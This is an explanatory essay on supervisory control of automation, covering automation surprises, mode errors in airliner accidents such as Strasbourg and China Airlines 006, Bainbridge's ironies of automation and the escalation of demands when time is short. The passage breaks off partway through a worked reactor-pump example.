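# Why strong, silent automation is hard to direct when time is short

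## What do brittle, strong, silent and hard to direct mean?

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight. Nurses do it with infusion pumps, traders with trading software and, more recently, people with AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, browsers and files. Supervisory control usually works, but specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have spent more than four decades on one way it fails. A system that performs well on ordinary days meets conditions its designers did not plan for, keeps acting, shows little of what it is doing, and leaves the person in charge very little time to sort out the problem. Such a system is brittle, strong, silent and hard to direct,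 and each term has a fairly exact meaning.

### An autopilot told to level off

A pilot who wants to climb to 10,000 feet and stay there enters the altitude into a panel and selects a climb. The autopilot raises the nose, and near the target it switches from climbing to levelling off, then to holding the altitude. Climbing, levelling off and holding are modes, which are configurations of a system that determine how it behaves and how it interprets inputs. Each switch near the target is an indirect mode change, because the automation makes it without an immediately preceding instruction from the pilot. On almost every flight, the pilot wants these changes.

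An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report for NASA, gives the example of an aircraft flying straight through the target. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally notice the misunderstanding from the movement of the aircraft rather than from their displays, and by then there may be too little time to recover.

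Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, another aircraft is crossing at 11,000 feet, and the pilot needs ten seconds to stop the climb. From 9,000 feet, a small label on her display shows that the aircraft will not level off. Her time budget, the time between the first available sign of trouble and the last moment when action can prevent harm, is 50 seconds. She has all of that time if she reads the label at once, but only 11 seconds if she doesn't notice the problem until the altimeter passes 10,300 feet.

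### The literal-minded machine

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, trace the worry that machines would be literal-minded to a 1950 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsold bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

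Wiener's factory has the wrong goal, or at least a badly worded one. Dekker and Woods use "literal-minded" slightly differently, to mean that a system cannot determine whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Its goal may be fine, but its actions suit a situation that does not exist. For example, if a pilot sets the pressure scale on her altimeter one inch of mercury too high, the instrument reads about 1,000 feet too high. The autopilot then levels off smoothly and precisely at an indicated 10,000 feet, when the plane is really at about 9,000.

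An engineer who tested that autopilot afterwards would find nothing wrong with it. Woods and Sarter often heard designers respond to evidence of trouble by saying that the system had "performed as designed". Dekker and Woods object that this defence depends on counting only the control software as "the automation" and leaving out the sensors, the alerts and the supervisor's controls. They found people doing this after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a single bad sensor reading triggered a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Their objection seems right, because the pilot has to supervise all of these parts together, including a bad sensor.

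### Bainbridge's ironies

Norbert Wiener had also seen that a person might understand a fast machine too late for it to help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worked out how this affects the person's job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process-plant control rooms, with some examples from the flight deck.

She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which there may be little planned support. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it is not working.

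Operators struggle to monitor an automated plant for two reasons. First, vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Second, the plant's owners bought the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this monitoring task impossible.

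Operators take over badly from automation because their manual skills fade without use and they don't have a clear picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. The controller keeps the readings normal, and the trend shows only once it is beyond control. Woods and Sarter describe the same problem in aircraft. Ice makes the lift on the two wings unequal, the autopilot quietly compensates, and the crew learn of the trouble only when the autopilot is near the limit of its authority. This leads to a bumpy transfer of control, which is a late or unprepared handover from automation to a person, followed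 by large control errors. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

In her five-page paper, she argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Some of her points rest almost entirely on logic, such as the last irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Her conclusion about time is empirical. She writes that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, but are less effective under it.

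### Where the phrase comes from

The wording came from aviation. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), a different Wiener, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, and his NASA colleague Curry asked whether designers should automate a function merely because they could. Earl Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment worked "as advertised" but required more planning and monitoring from the crew. Earl Wiener (1989) reported to NASA that pilots of the new computerised airliners were generally enthusiastic about flying them but had mixed feelings about workload, crew errors and their own ability to manage the flight.

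That work produced a list of questions that pilots asked about their aircraft, such as "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" Woods and Sarter extended the list, which was based on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. They used the same evidence to describe cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short".

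The "sometimes" matters because Woods and Sarter offer the phrase as a diagnosis and don't say how often it applies. They also say that most of these breakdowns end without significant consequences, largely because crews learn workarounds, warn one another about the awkward features and avoid using some of them.

### Strong, silent, hard to direct

Dekker and Woods give the three terms their fullest definitions. (David Woods is an author of both works, so the agreement between them is no independent confirmation.)

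Strong automation has the authority to act on its own, sometimes against the operator's inputs. One example is envelope protection, a function that can take control away from the crew when its inputs indicate that the aircraft is leaving its safe range of flight. The designers and the industry, not the pilots on board, gave it that authority years earlier.

Authority is what a system may control and whose command takes precedence. It differs from autonomy, which is how much the system can do without further instruction. An autopilot that could fly a whole route unaided but disengaged as soon as the pilot pulled on the control column would have plenty of autonomy but modest authority. Envelope protection plans nothing and does one narrow job, yet it can override the captain's inputs. The degree of automation is different from both, and refers to how much of a task is automated, from gathering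 information to choosing and carrying out actions. A system might do nearly all of a task and still need a person's approval before every action.

Silent automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, though it may show plenty of data. Observability is how easily an operator can extract the meaning of a system's state and activity from the data shown, and Woods and Sarter distinguish it from the mere presence of data. Their example is the mode labels on an airliner's main flight display. The labels are accurate and right in front of the pilots, but pilots still miss changes in them. One pilot said that changes could always sneak in unless you stared. Woods and Sarter propose testing a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. Their model of a good display is the moving map, which shows at a glance both the present position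 and what is coming.

Automation is hard to direct when an operator can't easily change what it is doing, at the pace events require, without switching it off. Such automation has low directability. If air traffic control clears the climbing aircraft to 12,000 feet instead of 10,000, the pilot can turn a knob in a second or two. Retyping a route through several pages of a flight computer takes much longer, and the aircraft gains 33 feet every second. A system that the operator can correct only by switching it off also has low directability. Woods and Sarter call that a poor architecture, because the person either leaves the whole job to the machine or takes all of it back while the situation is deteriorating.

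Norbert Wiener used a medical comparison that shows the difference between silent and hard to direct. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with ataxia may have good muscles but still falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An operator who has excellent controls but doesn't know what the system is doing is like the patient with ataxia.

### A better average with a worse edge

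A system is brittle if its performance drops suddenly when conditions move outside the range it was designed for. Its average reliability may not show this at all. Here are two invented systems, each doing the same 10,000 jobs.

| Conditions | Jobs | Failures of system A | Failures of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the design range | 9,900 | 198 (2%) | 99 (1%) |
| Just outside it | 80 | 4 (5%) | 40 (50%) |
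| Far outside it | 20 | 5 (25%) | 18 (90%) |
| All jobs | 10,000 | 207 (2.07%) | 157 (1.57%) |

A buyer who compares the bottom row chooses B, which is the better choice on that measure. A short trial would lead to the same choice. With one job in a hundred outside the design range, more than a third of hundred-job trials would contain no such job.

Conditions are unusual in about one in 23 of system A's failures, but in more than one in three of system B's. So the supervisor has to help B less often, but a much larger share of B's failures happen in situations that neither the system nor, probably, the supervisor has practised. The table shows only that the average can't tell us whether better systems are more brittle, not that they are.

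Brittleness is a serious problem when nobody can see the collapse, but it isn't always the worst way to fail. Engineers tend to admire graceful degradation, in which performance declines little by little, and often list it among the advantages of people over machines. Bainbridge thought it a bad goal for computers, because a slow decline is hard for the person monitoring the system to notice. On her reasoning, a system that collapses obviously is easier to supervise than one that gets gradually worse while its readings look normal.

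### Why the combination matters

A rough inequality puts these properties together. A supervisor can rescue the situation only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{redirect}} < T,$$

where $T$ is the time budget. Silence lengthens the first two terms. Low directability lengthens the third. Strength works on the other side, since a system that keeps acting with full authority on a false picture uses up $T$ while the supervisor is still thinking. Brittleness cuts $T$ as well, because a sudden fall gives little early warning.

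Any one of these properties is usually tolerable. People can manage a strong system if it shows clearly what it is about to do and they can correct it with a knob, or a silent one if it only makes suggestions. A system that is both strong and silent may do no harm when $T$ is a matter of days. But the owner of the bottle factory had six months and still ran out of time, so whether $T$ is long enough depends on how long people take to notice a problem.

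Under Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, operators must think and coordinate more as trouble grows or events speed up, so the left side of the inequality tends to grow just as the right side shrinks. Woods and Sarter report that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and its feedback is weak, but they don't quantify how much each factor adds.

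The central claim is that people can manage each property alone, but the combination is dangerous when the time budget is short. This claim is testable because it predicts that better feedback or quicker controls will rescue more situations, and will help most where the three times already add up to nearly the whole budget.

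## How do operators lose track of what an automated system is doing?

Operators usually lose track of an automated system some time before anything looks wrong. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, recorded one such case from a Boeing 737-300. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and entered that altitude in the flight management system, the computer that can fly a stored route. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead. They did, but left 31,000 feet in the computer.

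Later the aircraft reached the point where its display showed the descent beginning, but it kept flying level. The autopilot, the automatic throttles and the vertical navigation mode were all on. While the crew worked out what was wrong, their airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path. The airspeed rose to the aircraft's limit, and the steep descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

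Because an input was missing, the computer was not going to do what the crew expected. The mismatch did no harm during the cruise, and the feedback about it was weak because the relevant number appeared on only one of the keyboard unit's many pages. The crew discovered the problem only when the aircraft failed to descend.

Woods and Sarter describe the same sequence in automation surprises generally, though an indirect mode change can start it as easily as a pilot's entry. They identify three conditions for a surprise, which do the most harm together. The automation acts without being told to, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback. A 737 crew could have coped with the poor display if they had known that the cruise altitude entry affected the start of the descent, and they might not have needed to know this if the display had been better.

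### 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute

A person makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation (1993) considered a mode error one of the most likely explanations.

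A pilot can set the A320 autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees (flight-path-angle mode) or as a rate in feet per minute (vertical-speed mode). Both modes use the same knob and small window, and one button switches between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared at the time as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

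The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The rate this produces depends on speed:

$$\text{descent rate} = \text{ground speed} \times \tan(\text{descent angle})$$

The aircraft settled into a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the rate of approximately 800 given in the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993). The intended angle of 3.3° would have produced a similar rate, about 820 feet a minute, at a more normal approach speed of 140 knots. The aircraft was flying at 190 knots when it crashed, or roughly 19,240 feet a minute. Multiplying that by tan 3.3°, which is 0.0577, gives a descent of about 1,110 feet a minute, roughly a third of the actual rate.

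A descent of 3,300 feet a minute at a ground speed of 190 knots has an angle of 9.7 degrees, but the investigators reconstructed an angle of about 11 degrees. A headwind would explain the difference. At the same descent rate, 11 degrees implies a ground speed of about 168 knots, and the FAA mentions 30-knot winds in the airport's weather report. At the intended angle, the aircraft would have lost a little over 1,000 feet in the time available and passed about 1,200 feet above the summit.

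The captain could have made the wrong entry in several ways. The button that switches between angle and vertical speed also switches the autopilot between following a track and following a heading. Air Inter's procedure called for track and angle before the final turn, but the controller was giving the crew headings to fly, and the Commission thought the captain might have put off the change for that reason. He might then have forgotten it, or pressed an identical button by mistake. Or he might have meant to use vertical speed all along and dialled 33 because he remembered 3.3 from the briefing, in which case his error was in the value rather than the mode.

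The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) rated these explanations "quite probable" and a fault in the control panel "very improbable", but the investigators could not establish the reason with certainty. The A320's flight recorder did not store the flight targets pilots selected, so nobody could look up what the captain had entered.

Whatever he entered, the crew had just under a minute to notice the result. These times come from the Commission's reconstruction, which puts the start of the descent 58 seconds before impact. (The FAA's account gives about 45.)

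| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 58 | The autopilot leaves level flight at 5,000 feet |
| 41 | The vertical-speed needle is at its stop and amber; the co-pilot calls the landing gear down |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the correct path |
| 28 | The captain notices that the airspeed is high and extends the airbrakes |
| 18 | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum for that distance; neither pilot makes the height check |
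| 16 | The captain remarks that they must watch it doesn't descend |
| 1 | An automatic voice calls 200 feet |

The captain saw the airspeed rising, which was one effect of the steep descent, and treated it as a speed problem. His later remark suggests he was beginning to worry about height, but the co-pilot was telling him about their alignment with the approach path, and his attention probably went back to that. The autopilot was still flying when the aircraft hit the mountain.

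The Commission gave several reasons why neither pilot noticed what was happening. The controller's guidance had not lined them up with the approach path, so both were busy with the horizontal path and had left the vertical path entirely to the autopilot. They spoke to each other very little and skipped many of the required callouts. The instruments suited normal flight but did not give enough warning to a crew that had made a wrong entry. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. Neither pilot knew the A320 well, as the captain had 162 hours on it and the co-pilot 61.

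The captain knew that an A320 could descend unexpectedly fast. Less than seven weeks earlier, he had been flying another A320 when its descent steepened to 5,000 feet a minute as the autopilot approached the selected altitude. He noticed, overrode the autopilot and levelled off. The airline and the manufacturer never explained the event, so it may have had nothing to do with modes. But his response suggests that he was willing to overrule the autopilot when he saw a reason to.

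Within a month of the crash, the French regulator began warning airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). Later displays show the full "-3300".

### When nobody asked for the mode

At Strasbourg the autopilot probably stayed in the mode it was already in. Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash of an A320 at Bangalore to illustrate an indirect mode change. That aircraft was in open descent, a mode in which the engines idle, the aircraft holds its speed by lowering the nose, and the autopilot ignores altitude limits stored in the route.

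A pilot can select open descent deliberately by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But the mode also comes on if the pilot just selects a lower altitude while the autopilot is levelling off at the previous one. On Sarter and Woods's account, the Bangalore aircraft was within 200 feet of its old target when the pilot selected a new one, so turning the knob, which would usually only set the target altitude, also changed the mode. The crew realised this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods are inferring what the pilot believed from what he did, so their account of his thinking is plausible but not established.

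Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where forgetting the current mode has no effect until the user presses a key. But an autopilot in the wrong mode keeps flying the aircraft, so a pilot can come to harm by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted attention from mode errors to mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation will do. This includes knowing the current mode and which events will change it.

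### What pilots know and where they look

Accidents are a poor guide to how common these misunderstandings are, because investigators see only the flights that went badly. Sarter and Woods began by surveying 737-300 pilots at one airline, in a study published in 1992. They sent questionnaires to 887 pilots and received 135 replies, from pilots who averaged 944 hours on the aircraft. Of the respondents, 45 per cent agreed that there were still modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand. The figure was 54 per cent among those who had never flown another airliner with a computerised "glass" cockpit, and 11 per cent among the 19 who had.

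Pilots also described what had surprised them. Data entry accounted for 54 reports, most often because the airline was running three versions of the software that required different formats. Another 38 concerned the calculations behind automatic climbs and descents, and 28 concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In the most common of these, a pilot asks for a particular vertical speed, the airspeed drifts out of range, and the system switches to another mode, which may climb or descend at a very different rate. Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often pilots had these problems, though it is good evidence of the kinds they had.

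Sarter also watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they trained to fly the 737-300. Their difficulties with the basics mostly disappeared after the early sessions, but they still had trouble applying what they knew. A pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttles behave in a normal takeoff, yet be unable to work out what they would do in an aborted takeoff.

Sarter and Woods tested this more directly in a follow-up experiment, published in 1994. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were about to finish their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around situations that the survey and the training sessions had shown to be difficult, and asked the pilots questions during the flight.

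Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but most struggled with the unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how he would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles drive the engines to takeoff power, and if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the system, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, and one of the four who included it did not know why it was necessary. Only five pilots could predict both of the important mode labels that would appear during a takeoff.

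Near the end of the flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some of its markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was missing, although they were looking directly at the display. (The researchers did not time them, so the exact delays are unknown.)

Experience helped less than one might hope. The newcomers did much worse than the airline pilots on only three tasks, but one group had only six people, so the study could have missed smaller differences. Some participants said afterwards that they hadn't known about the gaps in their knowledge. If that is common, surveys will underestimate the problem, because pilots can't report misunderstandings they don't know they have.

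The experiment has some limitations. Pilots only described what they would do in an abandoned takeoff, and some said later that they could have held the levers back by hand. Each flew with an instructor instead of a colleague who might have caught a mistake. Sarter and Woods also chose events likely to expose gaps in pilots' knowledge, so the proportion who failed is a poor guide to ordinary flights. The experiment does show that a pilot can fly competently for a thousand hours and still misunderstand something he will need in an emergency.

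More advanced aircraft can still have these problems. In *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) put airline pilots through a full-mission simulation of the A320, and mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the A320's greater autonomy and the tighter links among its systems might be responsible, but their study did not isolate those features from other differences between aircraft.

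None of these experiments recorded where pilots were looking. A pilot who misses a mode change might not have looked at the label, or might have looked at it without understanding what it meant, and these problems would need different remedies. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described a study designed to distinguish between them. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew only the Boeing 747-400 made a one-hour simulated flight while equipment tracked their eyes. Three times during the flight, the experimenters artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards, they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

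In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) reported that pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at indications of how the automation was configured. Pilots frequently failed to check the modes they had selected themselves and frequently missed automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at a mode label but did not work out what it implied for the aircraft. Telling pilots to look at the labels more often would therefore help only when they hadn't looked.

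It is also sensible for pilots to look mainly at things like speed and altitude, because the wrong speed or altitude can be fatal, and because for most of a flight these readings show that the automation is working. But pilots who do this will often learn about a mode problem only after it has begun to affect the flight.

### Silent compensation

Sometimes the flight path looks right even while a problem grows, as when an autopilot quietly corrects for ice on the wings. An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to a bumpy transfer of control. Suppose something pulls an aircraft to the right, the pull grows by one unit every five seconds, and the autopilot can counter up to 20 units.

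For 100 seconds the aircraft flies straight, and a pilot watching its attitude and heading sees nothing unusual. If she disconnects the autopilot after 95 seconds, with the controls in their normal position, 19 units of pull act on the aircraft at once. She has to recognise the pull, find its direction and correct it, without having first handled a weaker one. A display of the autopilot's correcting force, with a warning at half its limit, would have alerted her after 50 seconds.

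Something like this happened to China Airlines flight 006 on 19 February 1985. The aircraft, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right-hand engine lost power. The greater thrust on the left tended to swing and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot had no control of the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left.

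The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, and the aircraft rolled to the right and dived into cloud. It fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control at about 9,500 feet and diverted to San Francisco. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, used this case in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) to argue that the trouble with aircraft automation was poor feedback rather than, as people commonly complained, too much automation. He thought the automation of the time was powerful enough to take over control but not intelligent enough to handle every abnormality or to keep people informed as a colleague would.

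Norman asks us to imagine that the captain had handed the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, he has automated the flying either way. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further left would probably say so, and the captain would learn of the problem while plenty of control remained. On this view, the same amount of automation would have been acceptable if it had kept the captain informed in the same way.

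The thought experiment is persuasive about what good feedback would look like, though it may be too generous to first officers, since the two pilots at Strasbourg hardly talked about the vertical path. The autopilot on flight 006 also turned the 747's control wheel as it compensated, so the captain had evidence of the compensation in front of him. But observability was low, because a preoccupied captain could learn from the wheel's position that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control only if he looked at the wheel and thought about why it was there.

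### Is complacency an explanation?

In its report on flight 006, the US National Transportation Safety Board (1986) reached a different conclusion from Norman's. It gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor his instruments properly, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Researchers disagree about whether such findings explain an accident.

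One group thinks they can, provided that investigators use the terms carefully. Complacency here means checking an automated system less often than one should because it usually works. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for people's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The Commission of Investigation described something similar at Strasbourg, where two busy pilots attended to the horizontal path and left the vertical path to the autopilot.

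Mica Endsley, an engineer, developed the related idea of situation awareness. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), she defined it as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who never sees a mode label has failed at perception, while one who reads it but doesn't realise the aircraft will now ignore an altitude limit has failed at understanding or projection.

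In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel objected that people who use terms like these only rename what they want to explain. Suppose an investigator says that a pilot missed a mode change because he had lost situation awareness. If the missed mode change is the only evidence of that loss, the claim doesn't explain why he missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel added that such claims are hard to disprove, and that people apply them to situations far from those in which they were studied. Dekker and Woods had made a similar complaint in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002).

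Woods and his colleagues describe these accidents as failures of coordination between people and machines. Woods and Sarter complain that reviewers tend to blame either human error or too much automation after an accident, as if people and machines worked separately and only one had failed. They also warn about hindsight, since someone who knows that the aircraft hit a mountain can easily pick out the instrument reading that should have alerted the crew. The Commission did this to some extent when it called the descent rate at Strasbourg "particularly obvious".

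Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, and that researchers can measure them separately from performance by using behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. For situation awareness, an experimenter can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the pilot what the aircraft is doing. A pilot might answer well but choose the wrong action, or the reverse, which would mean that situation awareness is not just another name for good performance.

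This answers the charge of circularity well in laboratory studies. It helps much less with an accident report, because investigators could question the captain of flight 006 only after the event.

In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) proposed a stricter test, under which a person is complacent only if he checks less often than an ideal monitor would. They argued that even an ideal monitor will miss some failures, because he has other things to look at. The Strasbourg procedure provides a rough standard of this kind, because it required a height check nine miles from the beacon. The aircraft was about 550 feet too low at that point, 18 seconds before it crashed. The crew's failure to make the check would be evidence of poor monitoring even if the aircraft had landed safely.

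"Failure of coordination" needs the same scrutiny, since almost any accident involving a person and a computer could fit the description. It becomes useful when it leads to a prediction, for example that the same crews would catch more wrong entries with a window that made the two modes look different. Someone who believes in complacency could accept that prediction too. The Commission listed the crew's weak cross-checking alongside the design of the autopilot controls and gave no estimate of how much each contributed. (Its analysis drew on work by Bainbridge and Woods, so its attention to design is not independent support for their views.)

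The two camps also overlap more than their arguments suggest. Christopher Wickens helped write the 2008 reply and also worked with Sarter on the 747 study, which found that failures to look, gaps in knowledge and poor displays all contributed.

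## What changes when time is short?

A pilot who notices an automation surprise still has to find out what is wrong and correct it. According to the escalation principle, this work increases as the problem gets worse. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) describes how that happens.

A fault can escalate because the parts of a plant or an aircraft depend on one another. A failing pump may overheat a motor, and the motor's failure may disable other equipment. Each disturbance sets off its own alarms and gives the operator more readings to watch, more explanations to consider and more plans to revise. Once she starts making corrections, she also has to distinguish their effects from those of the fault.

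She also needs other people more. Someone else may understand the pump better than she does, and the people running connected systems need to know what is happening. Talking to them takes time, and some decisions have deadlines after which nobody can reverse them.

### A leak on the way to orbit

Woods and Patterson's main example is a hydraulic leak during a space shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a controller on the ground saw an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit, which helps drive the shuttle's hydraulics. The controllers responsible recognised a leak at once. They had to know immediately whether it was bad enough to abort the ascent, and a quick calculation showed that the leak rate was below the preset limit. The shuttle continued to orbit.

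So far the problem was manageable, with clear symptoms and an existing rule for the most urgent decision. But the controllers' work kept growing. They had to tell the flight director and the rest of the team, and choose a response before the ascent ended. Their aim of protecting the power units conflicted with their aim of learning more about the leak. They decided to change the order in which the units would shut down so that they would get more diagnostic information, and the team passed the change to the astronauts.

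Then the controllers of other affected systems and the engineers who had designed the power units got in touch. Controllers and engineers held a series of meetings about how the leak might affect a planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth. Some questions they had settled came up again. More people joined to share the work and supply specialist knowledge.

Mission control coped well, partly because its controllers could overhear one another on audio channels called voice loops. A controller in charge of another system could learn about the leak from the flight director's update without interrupting anyone.

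Woods and Patterson picked this one incident to illustrate their principle, and they don't measure anyone's workload. They arrived at the principle by watching people deal with anomalies in many kinds of supervisory control, in both real and simulated incidents. The principle describes a pattern that experienced observers keep seeing, but it doesn't estimate how steeply the demands rise, which Woods and Patterson expect to vary by field.

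### Help at the wrong time

Automation can help people when they have little to do and add to their work when they are busiest. Earl Wiener called such systems "clumsy automation."

A flight computer might save a crew 20 minutes of work during the cruise but add two minutes of typing during the approach, for a net saving of 18 minutes. If the crew had only one minute to spare on the approach, they would now be a minute short, and an airline that compared total workload would miss the problem. Woods and Patterson conclude that designers should look at when the new work occurs and give much less weight to the average.

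Designers have trouble seeing that a system is clumsy in emergencies, because difficult situations are less common than ordinary ones and the system may work smoothly the rest of the time. Operators also protect themselves: when events speed up, they stop using the system or some of its modes. Because they get through the emergency, it is harder to see that the system didn't fit the work.

Something similar happened to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosing faults. People were reluctant to accept a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it, so developers added explanations. The program worked out its answer first and then explained it.

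This caused few visible problems while developers worked on faults that did not change. In a live incident, the program took no account of how busy the operator was. Its explanation might appear while she was testing her own theory, dealing with a second failure or checking whether a correction had worked. To use it, she had to stop, read it and connect it with data on other displays, and she could miss new events in the meantime. According to Woods and Patterson, operators ignored such programs.

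People who solve a problem together usually explain their thinking as they go. If a colleague wonders aloud whether the pressure is falling too fast, you can check the same gauge and disagree long before he has a conclusion to defend, which you can't do if he explains himself only when he gives his answer.

The nuclear industry had already run into this problem in the early 1980s, when it tried to automate fault diagnosis by other methods. The systems added to the flood of data operators faced after a fault, and the industry abandoned them.

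Woods and Patterson cite studies of these failures but give no figures for how often operators ignored a correct diagnosis. Some operators may have ignored programs because the diagnoses were poor, which better timing would not have fixed. An experiment that gave people the same explanation early or late in an incident would show how much timing matters.

### When every car asks at once

Working with automation can also become more burdensome across a whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars reportedly sent a surge of confirmation requests to the company's remote staff. Each request requires coordination between the automation and a person, which probably takes little effort on most days.

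A queue can build up quickly. In an invented example, 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. If the cars normally send 10 a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a car that then asks for help will wait five minutes.

Now suppose the situations are also more confusing, and each answer takes 45 seconds, 50% longer than before. The staff can handle only about 27 requests a minute. After ten minutes the backlog is about 330, and the wait is more than 12 minutes, over twice as long as before.

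On an ordinary day, cars have problems at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a company can plan its staffing from average demand. During a power cut, many cars have the same problem at once, and average demand is a poor guide to how many staff the company needs.

The reported surge is fairly weak evidence for the escalation principle, because we would expect a city full of unusual junctions to produce more questions even without the principle. The principle also implies that each question gets harder to answer as conditions worsen. Testing this would require records of how long the staff spent on each request before and during the power cut. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because a car can stop and wait for an answer, although it may block other people while it waits.

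### A late sign and a slow reaction

For a single operator, the inequality for rescue is more useful if it separates deciding from acting and also counts the time an action needs to take effect. She can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}} < A,$$

where $A$ is the time from the first available sign of trouble to the harm itself. The time budget is then $T = A - t_{\text{effect}}$. For the climbing aircraft, $A$ was 60 seconds and $T$ was 50.

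In a large plant, a remedy can take minutes to show an effect. Until it does, the operator doesn't know whether it has worked or whether to try another.

Suppose a pump that cools a reactor starts to fail at noon, and the reactor will overheat at 12:10. An automatic controller compensates by opening a valve, so the temperature looks normal until 12:07. A display of the valve's position would reveal the failure at 12:01.

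The operator has four possible remedies. Repairing the pump takes six minutes, starting a spare takes four, reducing the plant's output takes two, and an emergency shutdown takes 30 seconds, including the time each needs to take effect. A quick operator takes 45 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, and a slow one takes 90.

| First sign | Operator | Time left after deciding | Remedies still possible |
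|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 | Quick | 8 min 15 s | All four |
| 12:01 | Slow | 7 min 30 s | All four |
| 12:07 | Quick | 2 min 15 s | Reduce output or shut down |
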